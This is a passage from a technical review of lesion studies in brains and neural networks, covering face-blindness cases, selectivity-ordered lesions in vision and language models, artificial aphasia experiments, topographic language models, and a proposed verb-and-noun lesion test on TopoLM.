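A second experiment, in one monkey, had the opposite result. The average shift was significantly greater than zero (p = 0.043), but the correlation between prediction and observation was only 0.09 (p = 0.8). Those two values imply about ten data points, too few to distinguish no relationship from one as strong as in the first experiment. Mehrer and colleagues couldn't repeat this experiment in the other monkey because the signals from its implants had deteriorated.

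So the model can partly predict which sites will have larger effects, but the evidence that it can be used to steer behaviour is still weak. The researchers also didn't stimulate randomly chosen sites for comparison, so the significant average shift could have occurred without the model's guidance.

In the version of the paper published in 2026, Mehrer and colleagues add a comparison with a network trained without a spatial loss. This network predicted one monkey's neural responses about as well as the topographic network did, so the main benefit of the spatial loss in this experiment was that it gave the units meaningful positions.

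The researchers also compared the model with a patient who had electrodes over face-selective cortex. Stimulation through the electrodes made the patient see illusory faces on whatever object was in view. The researchers simulated stimulation in the model's face region and used an image generator to turn the altered activity into pictures. In one picture, a cat's tail became a second face. The resemblance is striking, but the researchers made the comparison only by eye, and the simulated current was 1,000 microamperes, 20 times what the monkeys received.

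### Face blindness and strokes

A face lesion in a network is meant to imitate prosopagnosia, or face blindness, in humans. The best-known candidate for where this deficit arises is the fusiform face area, a region on the underside of the brain that responds strongly to faces, especially in the right hemisphere.

Cohen, Soussand and colleagues (2019), in *Looking beyond the face area*, collected 44 published cases of face blindness caused by a brain lesion. The lesion touched the right fusiform face area in 29 cases but not in the other 15. Damage there is therefore common in face blindness, but it isn't the only cause. These cases can't be used to estimate how often such damage leads to face blindness, because all the patients already had the condition.

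They then used brain scans of 1,000 healthy adults to find which regions' activity normally fluctuates together with activity at each lesion's location. All 44 locations were linked in this way to the right fusiform face area. That result is partly a product of the method, because the researchers set their threshold so that at least one region would be linked to every lesion. But of the known face regions, only this one was linked to all 44. The connection was also stronger for these lesions than for 290 control lesions, and that comparison didn't depend on the threshold.

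Cohen and colleagues suggest that the linked regions may each do a different part of face recognition, or that a lesion elsewhere may disrupt the fusiform face area. The second explanation is the same as Farah's objection to the locality assumption.

Choosing patients by the site of their lesion rather than by their symptoms is a fairer way to find out how selective brain damage is. Rice, Kerry and colleagues (2021) did this in *Category-selective deficits are the exception and not the rule*, testing how well 64 patients with strokes affecting the back of the brain processed words, objects and faces. Most had deficits in all three or in none. A minority had a selective deficit, and for all of them word processing was the most affected.

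This doesn't rule out small specialized patches, because strokes are very large lesions. The average lesion in the study had a volume of 37 cubic centimetres. One muscimol injection silences about the volume of a sphere 2.5 mm wide, which is more than 4,000 times smaller. Even allowing for the larger human brain, such a stroke can destroy many patches at once. Also, 94 percent of the patients had lost part of their visual field, which can make every category harder to recognize.

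### When the map survives but recognition doesn't

Face regions can survive damage to nearby cortex. *The Face-Processing Network Is Resilient to Focal Resection of Human Visual Cortex* describes Patient S.P., who had surgery to remove part of the right occipital cortex, including the occipital face area. Brain scans one month and eight months after the operation showed that the remaining face regions on that side had kept their positions and their selectivity. This conflicts with theories that treat the occipital face area as the first stage of face processing and the source of input to the later stages. The remaining regions most likely also receive input by other routes.

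Stable selectivity doesn't guarantee normal recognition, though. In *Evidence for Individual Face Discrimination in Non-Face Selective Areas*, Dricot, Sorger and colleagues (2008) studied PS, a patient with a selective problem recognizing faces. PS's lesion also included the right occipital face area but spared the fusiform face area. *Acquired prosopagnosia* describes another patient with face blindness in whom both areas were structurally intact.

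In a network, too, a lesion could leave the rest of the map looking normal while performance falls. So researchers who lesion an early layer should test recognition directly, as well as check whether later layers still have face patches.

Comparisons with patients are also limited because brains can adapt after damage. *Functional resilience of the neural visual recognition system post-pediatric occipitotemporal resection* covers nine people who had lost visual cortex on one side in childhood. Category selectivity in their remaining hemisphere was like that of healthy people. They were still less accurate at recognizing faces and objects, but not words.

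The lesioned networks had no chance to adapt, so in this respect they are more like the monkeys than like patients months or years after a stroke. Rajalingham and DiCarlo tested the monkeys within about three hours of an injection. To model the patients more closely, researchers could retrain the undamaged part of a lesioned network before testing it.

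## Do networks trained without a map break in the same way?

Monkey cortex and topographic networks both have maps, so comparing them can't show whether the map makes their deficits selective. Ordinary networks can help because they have no map. They have no patches to lesion, but researchers can still lesion their units in order of selectivity. In vision networks without maps, these lesions cause clearly selective deficits. The evidence from language models is more mixed, partly because a model that has lost language can't do most other tasks either.

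### Faces and objects in one network

Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, studied a VGG-16 image network trained simultaneously to recognize 1,714 people and 423 categories of object. Nothing in its design kept the two tasks apart.

The lesions targeted filters in the last convolutional layer. A filter is a set of weights that the network applies at every position in the picture, so removing one filter removes all the units that detect the same feature in different places. For each task, the lesions targeted the 20 percent of filters whose loss hurt that task most (Miao, 2025). A selectivity-ordered lesion would instead rank filters by how strongly they respond.

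The network had a distinct set of face filters, and lesioning them selectively impaired face recognition, according to Lado (2025). Dobs and colleagues also found separation between other visual categories, but only "to varying degrees". Faces and objects may be a favourable case for finding separation, since telling people apart and naming objects were separate tasks with separate training pictures.

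Two follow-ups from 2025 used the same network. Lado compared many measures of selectivity with the effects of lesions, across layers and stages of training, to see whether the measures agree. Miao disabled the filters for one task, either once at the start or continuously, and then retrained the network on one task or both, so that the surviving filters could take over the lost function, as can happen after a stroke.

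### Selective units in a network trained without labels

Training on separate tasks might have caused the face filters to separate from the others. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, ruled this out by training AlexNet, a small image network, on 1.2 million photographs without any category labels. The network learned to produce similar outputs for two altered copies of the same photograph and different outputs for different photographs.

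A standard brain-imaging localizer still found units selective for faces, bodies, scenes and written words. In one late layer, 35.7 percent of the units preferred one of these four categories, compared with 14.6 percent before training. The untrained network's preferences were also weaker and disappeared with a second set of pictures.

To measure recognition, the researchers froze the network and trained a simple classifier on its output to identify 1,000 object categories. The right answer was among the classifier's five best guesses 61.5 percent of the time. They then set all the face-selective units in every layer to zero and tested the classifier again. They did the same for the other three groups of units.

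The ten categories most impaired by the face lesion lost an average of 53.2 percentage points, but gained 2.4 points after the scene lesion. The researchers chose these categories with one set of images and measured the losses with another, so picking extremes doesn't fully explain the gap. Still, most of the 1,000 categories lost less than these ten.

The pattern of damage across all the categories from one kind of lesion was almost unrelated to the pattern from another. The average correlation was 0.02, and for faces and scenes it was −0.21. When Prince and colleagues lesioned random groups of units of the same size, the losses no longer varied meaningfully between categories.

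None of the 1,000 categories was "face", but the face lesion impaired recognition of several dog breeds, as well as "seat belt" and "cradle", whose pictures often contain people. A classifier can learn to use a human face as a clue to a seat belt, and it does worse without that clue. The word lesion impaired recognition of padlocks and wallets, but also of insects, perhaps because the thin lines of insects resemble letters.

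The more strongly a category had activated the lesioned units in the intact network, the more accuracy the network tended to lose on that category, with an average correlation of −0.57. Lesioning the face units also reduced accuracy on the other categories those units responded to, so the deficits look graded, as they did in the interactive topographic network.

### Removing the language units from ordinary language models

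The largest language experiment came a year before Topo-Omni, from some of the same researchers. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) ran a localizer on ordinary language models with 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words. They recorded every unit at the output of every layer, which gives 131,072 units in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They ranked the units by how much more strongly each responded to the sentences than to the made-up words, then disabled the top 1 percent, wherever they were in the network. For comparison, they disabled the same number of units drawn at random from the rest.

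The difference is easy to see in the models' writing. Given "The quick brown fox", the intact models continued with "jumps over the lazy dog". Mistral-7B still did so after losing a random 1 percent of its units, but it produced "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool" after losing its language-selective units.

The researchers also measured accuracy on three benchmarks. SyntaxGym tests knowledge of sentence structure. BLiMP presents pairs of sentences and checks whether the model prefers the grammatical one. GLUE covers broader understanding, such as judging whether a review is positive. Averaging the published scores of the ten models gives these results:

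| Benchmark | Intact | Top 1% of language units disabled | Random 1% disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| SyntaxGym | 80.8% | 34.4% | 78.0% |
| BLiMP | 82.7% | 58.7% | 80.8% |
| GLUE | 56.5% | 41.3% | 54.0% |

Guessing on BLiMP gives 50 percent, so the models lost about three quarters of their above-chance score. Disabling just one in 800 units of Gemma-2B, 46 in total, lowered its average over the three benchmarks from 69.7 to 45.4 percent. Disabling the same fraction of Llama-3.1-8B, 163 units, lowered its average by less than 2 points, so models differ a great deal in how much they depend on their most selective units.

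The random lesions are an imperfect control because AlKhamissi and colleagues matched them for the number of units but not for how active those units normally are. Zeroing a highly active unit disturbs the later layers more than zeroing a less active one, regardless of what the units do. If the language-selective units are also unusually active, that could account for some of the damage. Random units with the same range of activations would make a better comparison.

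There is also no spared capability, so the result isn't a dissociation. People with damage only to the brain's language areas can often still do arithmetic and reason about other people's beliefs. A language model reads every question as text, and AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that it can't do any verbal task once its language units are gone. But they also found that these units respond less to equations and code than to sentences. Giving the lesioned models sums with no words around them would fairly test whether arithmetic can survive without language.

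### Weaker results for reasoning and social inference

In the same study, the researchers looked for two other groups of units. In people, a set of brain regions called the multiple demand network becomes more active as a task gets harder. To find a counterpart in language models, the researchers compared responses to 100 hard sums and 100 easy ones. They then tested the models on 4,914 multiple-choice mathematics questions.

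Disabling the top 1 percent of these units lowered the average score of ten models from 37.5 to 34.3 percent, while random lesions lowered it to 35.7 percent. Guessing among the four answers would give 25 percent. Two of the models scored 28 percent or less when intact, so lesions could hardly lower their scores.

AlKhamissi and colleagues expected a true multiple demand network to matter more for harder questions, and they report this pattern in three of the models. Their scores show it in Llama-2-13B, which lost 5.5 points on the hardest questions and none on the easiest. But Phi-3.5-Mini, another of the three, lost 14 points on the easiest questions and fewer than 5 on the hardest. Its overall loss of 8 points was still real, since random lesions didn't reduce its score at all.

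The results for theory of mind, the ability to infer what other people believe, were weaker still. The localizer compared ten stories about a person's false belief with ten about an outdated photograph or map. In the test, someone moves an object while another character is either present or absent, and the model must predict where that character will look for it. The average score fell from 64.9 to 60.0 percent after the targeted lesion and to 60.1 percent after a random one.

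Mistral-7B seems to be an exception. Doubling the lesion to 2 percent of units lowered its accuracy on false beliefs from 79 to 40 percent and raised its accuracy on true beliefs from 66 to 72 percent. Random lesions of that size lowered false-belief accuracy only to 67 percent. A simpler explanation than a selective loss of theory of mind is that the lesion made the model more likely to name the object's present location, which is the right answer to true-belief questions and the wrong answer to false-belief questions. Random lesions to 1 percent of units shifted Phi-3.5-Mini in the same direction, lowering its false-belief accuracy from 51 to 18 percent and raising its true-belief accuracy from 86 to 97 percent.

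Twenty stories are also very few for choosing among so many units. If none of a model's 131,072 units had a real preference for stories about beliefs, about 1,310 would still pass a one-sided test at p = 0.01 by chance. The researchers disabled exactly 1,310 units in a model of that size. The weak result may therefore reflect a poor localizer, so it doesn't show that the models lack specialized units for social inference.

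### Do damaged language models develop aphasia?

Researchers can also test whether a lesion damages one part of language and spares another. Aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage, has long been evidence of such divisions in people. In Broca's aphasia, speech is effortful and ungrammatical but comprehension is relatively good. In Wernicke's aphasia, speech is fluent but makes little sense. Each is a syndrome, a set of symptoms that tend to occur together. Three studies from 2026 damaged ordinary language models and compared the effects with patients' symptoms. They reached different conclusions about whether anything like these syndromes appears.

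Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, report that it does. They used two related models. One was a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains 64 small subnetworks, called experts, and uses 8 of them for each word or piece of a word. The other was a dense model, which uses all of its units every time. To find the parts linked to each syndrome, they trained the models further on transcripts of patients' speech and scored every weight by

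importance = Σ |g × θ|

where θ is the weight, g is the gradient (how fast the loss changes as the weight changes), and the sum runs over the training steps. Setting a weight to zero changes the loss by roughly g × θ, so the score estimates how much the model relies on that weight to predict the patients' speech. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.2 adds 0.1 at one step, and a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0 adds nothing. The researchers added up the scores within each expert, or within each group of units in the dense model, and damaged the top 2 percent. In the mixture-of-experts model, that is about 20 of 1,024 experts.

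Wang and colleagues tested the damaged models with written items from a clinical examination scored out of 100, where a score below 93.8 counts as aphasia. The intact models scored between 93.97 and 94.82, so even slight damage could take them below that cutoff. Larger lesions lowered the score further, and targeted lesions lowered it more than random ones. In the mixture-of-experts model, the Wernicke lesion did more harm than the Broca lesion, while in the dense model the curves for the two lesions converged. They conclude that experts make language functions easier to separate.

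The score can't support much of that conclusion, because it adds up speech, comprehension, repetition and naming into one measure of aphasia severity, and two patients with opposite symptoms can get the same total. A gap between the two curves shows that one set of experts matters more overall, not that the two lesions cause different kinds of deficit. The study's evidence for different deficits is a set of replies to "How are you today?", which the Broca-lesioned mixture-of-experts model answered with "Yes". A separate classifier recognized Broca-like and Wernicke-like text with 80 to 95 percent consistency, but that text came from the models trained to imitate patients, not the lesioned ones.

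The choice of targets is also indirect, because the units a model needs to predict Broca-like speech aren't necessarily the ones whose loss would cause it. Any units that help produce short, halting phrases would get high scores from training on patients' speech, but removing them might make the output less like Broca's aphasia.

Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, lesioning five models of about 1 billion parameters in 2,528 ways. Each lesion zeroed between a quarter and all of the weights in one attention or feed-forward matrix of one layer. An automated scorer then checked 112,426 model responses and 6,000 responses from people with and without aphasia for the same 21 symptoms.

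Every symptom appeared in the models, but in very different proportions:

| Symptom | Human responses | Lesioned models |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning unclear | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Trouble finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |

The models' symptoms also did not cluster into classical syndromes. In a smaller set of texts annotated by human experts, 50 of 306 human texts matched the pattern of a classical syndrome, while none of the 255 model texts did. Roll and colleagues found lesions whose effects resembled one type of aphasia more than another, but these resemblances were small compared with the differences. In the main analysis, they always used each model's most likely next word, which encourages repetition, so some of the loops may come from this method.

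Damaging the feed-forward modules, though, produced more vague, formulaic and off-topic text than damaging attention, which did more harm to fluency and the form of words. The difference was small at first but roughly doubled when the researchers removed whole matrices.

Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) reach a conclusion between the two in *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*. They added random noise to the weights of one layer at a time in a 13-billion-parameter model, then asked it to name pictures and complete sentences. They had already built a formula from about 200 stroke patients' data that predicts the location of brain damage from a patient's mix of errors. They fed the model's errors into this formula and compared the predicted damage with the real damage of the five patients whose errors were most similar to the model's.

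The match was better than with random patients in 67 percent of the naming conditions and 68 percent of the sentence conditions, compared with about 50 percent expected by chance. The improvement was modest, a median rise in correlation of 0.07 to 0.08. Some of this improvement is built into the method. The formula was fitted to these same patients, so if it works at all, it should map any mix of errors to damage like that of patients with a similar mix, whether the errors came from a language model or were made up. Running invented error profiles through the formula would show how much of the match is due to the model.

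### Why the aphasia studies disagree

Much of the conflict comes from differences in what each study lesioned. Wang and colleagues chose targets from every layer based on their link with patients' speech, much as a selectivity-ordered lesion does. Roll and colleagues damaged one matrix, and Fridriksson and colleagues one layer, without checking what the weights did. If the units for grammar are scattered through the model, damaging one matrix will hit a few of them and many unrelated units. We wouldn't expect that to impair grammar alone, even in a model with highly specialized units.

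So the absence of syndromes in the second study doesn't rule out selective deficits. The first study doesn't establish them either, because its score measures only severity. Applying the 21-symptom checklist to the models with targeted lesions would do much to settle the question.

The studies agree that more damage does more harm and that the site affects the kind of error, but they also conflict on which layers matter most. Roll and colleagues found that lesions in the earlier layers did the most harm and that lesions beyond about 70 percent of the depth had almost no effect. Fridriksson and colleagues found that the first five of 40 layers were fairly robust and that semantic errors were most common after damage to layers 8 to 20. Model size may contribute to this disagreement, since Roll and colleagues saw no symptoms in a 7-billion-parameter model until they damaged more than one layer.

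### Lesions for one language at a time

A multilingual study gives better evidence of selectivity. In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) lesioned six models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. They used the same kind of importance score to find a core of weights that mattered for English, Chinese and French alike, and other weights that mattered mainly for one of the three. They zeroed the top 1 percent of each set.

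They judged the damage mostly by how well the models' activations predicted brain scans of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in their native language. The core lesion reduced the average correlation with brain activity by about 60 percent, but it also wrecked the models' ability to predict text. In one case, perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next words a model is choosing between, rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million, which is worse than guessing evenly among all the words the model knew. We can't tell from this whether the core has any special relation to the brain, because a model that broken would be unlikely to predict anything well.

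The lesions for single languages were milder and more informative. Removing the English weights hurt predictions of brain activity most for English speakers, and the French and Chinese lesions did the same for their own speakers. This is a double dissociation between each pair of languages, although it applies to these predictions and not to the ability to use the language. The deficits were graded, with English and French lesions affecting each other's speakers more than they affected Chinese speakers, as one would expect if related languages share more of the model.

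Cui and colleagues took the core weights in equal proportion from every layer and every component. Removing this core did enormous damage, even though it was about as unlike a compact patch as a lesion target can be.

### What a map changes

Selective deficits come from lesioning selective units, which ordinary training produces even without a spatial loss. The map determines whether those units sit together in one compact patch that can be lesioned.

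Suppose 100 of a layer's 1,000 units are selective for faces. A selectivity-ordered lesion can disable exactly those 100 units whether or not the layer has a map. A focal lesion can do the same if the face units fill a disc on the sheet. If they are scattered at random, a disc of 100 units contains about 10 face units and 90 others, and a disc would have to cover about 950 units to include 95 of the face units.

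This calculation doesn't show whether a map also makes capabilities more separable. Prince and colleagues' lesions look more selective than those in the interactive topographic network, but the two networks differ in architecture and training, and the tests differed too. Neither Prince and colleagues nor Dobs and colleagues compared their network with a matched topographic one. Topo-Omni has a matched version without a map, but the researchers didn't lesion it.

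A scattered list of units is as easy to switch off as a disc-shaped patch if each unit can be selected by number. A compact patch helps when the list is unreliable, as it probably was for theory of mind. In an ordinary model, nothing marks a belief-related unit that the localizer missed. In a smooth map, the missed unit is likely to sit among others that the localizer found, so lesioning the whole patch will include it, along with any unrelated units there. Whether this is worthwhile for language depends on how cleanly a model such as TopoLM groups its language units into patches, and on what else those patches do.

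## What is known about lesions in topographic language models?

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that disables a patch of a topographic language model and measures which abilities the model loses. Rathi and colleagues mapped TopoLM in detail, compared its maps with brain scans and tested the intact model on standard benchmarks, but they report no lesions in the main text or appendix. Binhuraib and colleagues took a similar approach with Topoformer. The closest experiment to a lesion is a compression experiment by Deb and colleagues. Ranka and colleagues patched activations in topographic vision transformers but left language models to future work.

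We don't know whether a model needs its verb patch to handle verbs. The published maps support some predictions, though, and the missing lesion experiment would take fairly little compute.

### Pruning and shrinking the sheet

Deb and colleagues trained language models of about 125 million parameters with and without their spatial loss, then set the smallest weights to zero. They call this "lesioning", but engineers usually call it pruning. At the same level of pruning, performance fell less in the models trained with the spatial loss than in those trained without it.

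Pruning removes the connections that contribute least, wherever they are, whereas a focal lesion silences whole units, including their strongest connections. If a unit has incoming weights of 2, 0.1 and −0.05, pruning the two smallest leaves it working almost as before, while a lesion stops it entirely. Deb and colleagues also measured only overall performance, so they couldn't have noticed a loss confined to one capability.

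In their other, more informative compression test, they shrank the topographic layers along the height and width of the sheet, so that fewer weights represented each neighbourhood. Shrinking these layers by 80 percent cut the whole model from 125.6 to 102.3 million parameters, and the models with the strongest maps lost the least performance. Neighbouring units in these models must therefore carry much the same information.

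However, resilience to shrinking is no reason to expect resilience to focal lesions. Shrinking the sheet keeps some weights in every neighbourhood, whereas a disc-shaped lesion removes a unit together with its near-copies.

Deb and colleagues also found clusters that would make good targets. They swapped words at various distances and measured how much each unit's response changed, which shows how far the unit's "integration window" extends. They described the window with the formula

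θ(Δ) ≈ c(Δ + 1)^(−a) + (1 − c)e^(−bΔ)

where θ is the remaining influence of a word Δ places away, and c sets the balance between a slowly fading term and a quickly fading one. If a and b are both 1, a word ten places away keeps 9 percent of its influence under the slow term and less than 0.01 percent under the fast one. The slow term dominated in some clusters and the fast term in others, while a third kind of cluster fitted neither.

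Disabling a long-window cluster should impair agreement between a verb and a distant subject more than agreement between neighbouring words. The researcher would have to compare patches within one layer, because short windows dominate the early layers and long windows dominate the middle ones. A difference between patches in different layers could therefore be due to depth rather than window length.

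### Which maps would make good targets?

TopoLM has 12 blocks, each with an attention module and a feed-forward module. Each module's output has its own 28-by-28 sheet, for a total of 24 sheets and 18,816 units. The spatial loss lowered the model's score on the grammar benchmark BLiMP from 76 to 71 percent, but the model scored 68 percent on the broader GLUE benchmark, compared with 65 percent without the spatial loss.

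To find language clusters, Rathi and colleagues started from the unit most selective for sentences over made-up words. They kept adding the most selective neighbour until the selectivity was no longer significant, then repeated the process elsewhere on the sheet. They found many clusters, some with more than 100 units. Most clusters resembled one another in how they responded to sentences, scrambled words and grammatical nonsense. If these clusters also serve the same function, disabling one may have no visible effect, and a researcher would have to disable several together.

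The verb and noun maps offer a narrower target. Their clustering depends heavily on which words the researchers use:

| Contrast | Moran's I in TopoLM | Moran's I without the spatial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Verbs against nouns | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Verbs against nouns, after blurring | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Concrete verbs against concrete nouns | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| Abstract verbs against abstract nouns | 0.23 | 0.12 |

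The concrete words include "knit", "poke", "rice" and "goose", and the abstract ones include "heal", "dwell", "clue" and "guide". If grammatical class organized the map, abstract words should also cluster by class. They barely do, so the map probably reflects meaning, roughly the distinction between actions and things. A lesion to the "verb" patch might therefore impair the model's use of "knit" but not "dwell".

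Topoformer is a worse place than TopoLM to look for a verb patch. Rathi and colleagues calculated a version of Moran's I only within clusters of significantly selective units, and got 0.52 for TopoLM and −0.51 for Topoformer. The negative score means that neighboring units tend to alternate between high and low values. They suggest that Topoformer scored lower partly because it has a map only in its attention layers, which mainly relate words to each other, while the test items were only one or two words long.

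Topoformer's maps are clearer for whole sentences. Binhuraib and colleagues tested eight contrasts with 76 sentences each. They found strong maps for animate versus inanimate, concrete versus abstract, and visual versus motor meanings, but only weak ones for sentences that differ in a single grammatical detail.

Even the strong maps pose a problem for lesion studies, because units' average activity was nearly the same for both kinds of sentence. Suppose a unit averages 10.0 on animate sentences and 9.8 on inanimate ones. With enough sentences, this difference is highly statistically significant, but setting the unit to zero removes almost as much activity on inanimate sentences as on animate ones. Zeroing an "animate" patch could therefore do broad damage. Holding the unit at its overall average of 9.9 would remove the difference but keep the shared activity. Ordinary transformers show this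 too, so the overlap isn't caused by the topographic map.

### How blurring hides mixed patches

Rathi and colleagues imitated a brain scanner by replacing each unit's activity with a weighted average of its own activity and that of the units around it. The weights follow a bell curve, and a neighbour that shares an edge on the grid counts half as much as the unit itself. The unit's own activity therefore gets only about 22 percent of the total weight.

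Suppose one unit responds 4 more strongly to nouns than to verbs, while all the units around it respond 2 more strongly to verbs. The unit's blurred verb-minus-noun difference is 0.22 × (−4) + 0.78 × 2 = 0.68. On the blurred map, the noun unit looks like a mild verb unit and the patch looks uniform. A lesion acts on the real units, so it would remove the noun unit along with the verb units.

Blurring can even create clusters in random data. Neighbouring averages share most of their inputs, so applying these weights to a grid of independent random numbers raises Moran's I from 0 to about 0.60. The model without a spatial loss has the same score after blurring, so the blur alone could explain its apparent clusters. TopoLM's score of 0.81 is well above that level, so its clusters are real, but the score still overstates how uniform they are.

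The unblurred Moran's I of 0.48 is the value that matters for planning a lesion. At that value, if a unit's preference for verbs is two standard deviations above average, its neighbours' preferences are, on average, only about one above. If the preferences follow a bell curve, about one in seven of those neighbours falls on the noun side of the average. With a value of 0.80 or 0.81, fewer than one in 200 would. The concrete-word map has a value of 0.80 without blurring, so a disc placed on it should hit far fewer unrelated units.

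### Why a patch is harder to define in a transformer

In the interactive topographic network, the face regions of successive areas line up, but TopoLM's clusters don't, because Rathi and colleagues shuffled the unit positions separately for each sheet. When they trained a version without shuffling, the same spatial pattern repeated through the whole network, which lowered the spatial loss without each layer having to form its own map.

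Each module adds its output to the residual stream, and units with the same index, such as unit 12 of every module, add to the same number in that stream. But shuffling puts these corresponding units in different places on different sheets. A disc that covers 20 percent of a sheet contains 157 units, and only about 31 of their counterparts would fall inside a disc at the same location on the next sheet.

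The residual stream also carries information around the damage, because the output of earlier modules passes the lesion unchanged and later modules can still add to it. If four modules add 2, 1, −0.5 and 3 to one number in the stream, the total is 5.5. Disabling the unit that adds 1 leaves 4.5, if the other modules behave as before. A single 157-unit disc also covers less than 1 percent of TopoLM's units.

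In the interactive topographic network, all information about a picture must pass through the last area to reach the output. In TopoLM, information can bypass a lesioned patch, so if lesioning a single disc did no harm, it would be hard to tell whether the patch was unnecessary or the same information was available elsewhere.

Rathi and colleagues note that their model has no continuous tissue because each layer has a separate map. A simulated electric current would therefore stop spreading at the edge of one layer's map, which they see as an obstacle to modelling perturbations such as microstimulation.

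In Topoformer, the effect of a lesion also depends on which sheet it hits. The attention score between two words is a sum over the key units, each multiplied by the total of a local pool of queries. Disabling a patch of keys removes some terms from that sum and changes which words the model draws on. A lesion to the attention output instead removes some of the information already gathered from those words. Lesion discs of the same size on different sheets could therefore produce different deficits, even if both sat on an "animate" cluster.

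Topo-Omni avoids the bypass because AlKhamissi and colleagues routed its whole residual stream through the sheet. A lesion therefore affects everything that passes from one layer to the next.

### Topo-Omni's language and reasoning clusters

AlKhamissi and colleagues gave text directly to Topo-Omni's language module and found three groups of selective units. One group responds more to sentences than to lists of made-up words. Another, which they compare to the brain's multiple demand network, responds more to multi-step arithmetic than to questions about stories. The third responds more to questions about false beliefs than to questions about outdated photographs.

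| Group | Units | Average preference, in standard deviations | How often a typical unit responds more to a random preferred input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 622 | 1.39 | 84% |
| Arithmetic reasoning | 586 | 0.54 | 65% |
| Theory of mind | 598 | 0.15 | 54% |

The percentages assume bell curves of equal width, and 50 percent would mean no preference. The language units are much more selective than the face units, whose average preference was 0.36. The theory-of-mind units are barely selective. When AlKhamissi and colleagues measured clustering, they had to relax their statistical threshold from 0.001 to 0.05 to find any theory-of-mind units.

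They didn't report lesioning, suppressing or driving any of these three groups. Their interventions covered only the visual regions.

All three groups were more clustered in Topo-Omni than in the version without a spatial loss, but by a much smaller margin than the visual and auditory regions. AlKhamissi and colleagues attribute the smaller margin to training the sheet on videos and then using text to find these groups. Adding text to the training would test that explanation, and it would be worth doing before any lesion study because a disc-shaped lesion requires a compact target, however selective the units are.

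With better maps, arithmetic and theory of mind would be a more useful pair to test than language and arithmetic, because a model that has lost its language units can't read the arithmetic question either. The contrast used to identify arithmetic units also needs to be stricter, since it would select a unit that simply responds to numbers. The tests should include questions that contain numbers but need no calculation, such as finding a phone number in a message. If the lesion impairs those too, the patch isn't specific to reasoning.

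### A decisive experiment on TopoLM

The best available test is to lesion TopoLM's concrete verb and noun clusters. A researcher could train five copies with the spatial loss and five without, using different starting weights. Rathi and colleagues trained each of their models for five days on four GPUs, so training ten would take about 200 GPU-days. Lesioning the models would require no further training.

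The researcher would find the patches using half of a set of several hundred concrete verbs and nouns of similar length and frequency, and keep the other half for the tests. The words should appear without "to" or "the", to make sure that these small words don't produce the clusters. Rathi and colleagues found that the clusters became more distinct without them, so the clusters don't depend on them.

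On each sheet, the researcher would find the verb and noun peaks in the unblurred map and disable discs of 20, 39, 78, 157 and 314 units, or 2.5 to 40 percent of the sheet. Holding the disabled units at their average activity on ordinary text would avoid removing activity that verbs and nouns share. The small discs are important because Rathi and colleagues trained TopoLM without dropout, so it never ran with missing units during training.

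The researcher would lesion one sheet at a time, then all 24 together, with each disc at that sheet's own peak, so that the network can't bypass the damage to a single sheet. The unshuffled version of TopoLM allows another check. Its pattern repeats from layer to layer, so the researcher could lesion the same position in every sheet, like a column through the cortex.

Verbs and nouns are hard to test separately because sentences mix them. To predict "sweater" after "She knitted a", the model has to understand the verb "knitted", although the answer is a noun. A verb lesion could therefore impair this prediction even if verbs and nouns used separate units. To avoid this problem, each item could pair words of the same class. The model could choose between "sew" and "sink" after "to knit and", or between "duck" and "brick" after "a goose and a". If the intact model scored about 85 percent on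 1,000 items per class, each score would have a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points.

The controls would be the ones that any sound lesion test needs, including random discs and selectivity-ordered lesions in the models without a map. Random discs must also cover all 24 sheets when the verb discs do. The main hypotheses then predict different results:

| Hypothesis | Verb disc on one sheet | Verb discs on all 24 sheets |
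|---|---|---|
| Separate modules for verbs and nouns | Verb score falls; noun score holds until the disc crosses a border | The same pattern, with larger losses |
| Overlapping, graded regions | Verb score falls most; noun score also falls, even with small discs | The same pattern, with larger losses |
| Fully distributed processing | Both scores fall as much as after a random disc | Both scores fall as much as after random discs |
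| Specialized patches that back each other up across layers | Little or no loss | Verb score falls sharply |

Where the table predicts a selective loss for verbs, lesions at the noun peaks should cause a selective loss for nouns instead. If layers compensate for each other, the noun score after the combined verb lesion would show whether the patches are modular or graded.

A second set of test items with abstract words would show what the patch does. If the lesion impairs performance on action verbs like "knit" but not on abstract verbs like "dwell", the patch supports the meanings of actions. If it impairs both, the patch supports verbs as a grammatical class, even though abstract verbs hardly appear on the map.

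To test whether the map makes verb and noun processing more separable, a researcher would disable the 157 most verb-selective units on every sheet of both kinds of model. A more selective deficit in TopoLM would mean that the spatial loss had changed how processing is divided among the units, as well as where the units lie.

Lesioning a single disc will probably cause almost no deficit, because the residual stream can carry information around it, while lesioning all 24 will probably cause a graded one. Overlap seems common in language models. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the lesions that produce Broca-like and Wernicke-like answers in ordinary models share far more attention heads than expected by chance. If a lesion cleanly removed concrete verbs but left nouns intact, that would be surprising, and good evidence that a language model can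 contain something close to a module.

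## Could a smooth map be used to remove hazardous knowledge?

Language models learn some things their developers would rather not give to everyone, such as how to work with dangerous viruses or break into computer systems. If that knowledge were located in one patch of a topographic model's sheet, a developer could delete the patch before releasing the model, or leave it active only for vetted users.

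No one appears to have tried removing hazardous knowledge from a topographic model. The closest experiment suppressed Topo-Omni's face region. It targeted a type of picture rather than a body of facts, and it left every unit in place. A spatial loss alone would probably work poorly for removal, because it affects which units respond alike, not which text each unit learns from. Newer training methods control which units learn from which text, and they already remove knowledge fairly well from small and medium-sized models that have no map.

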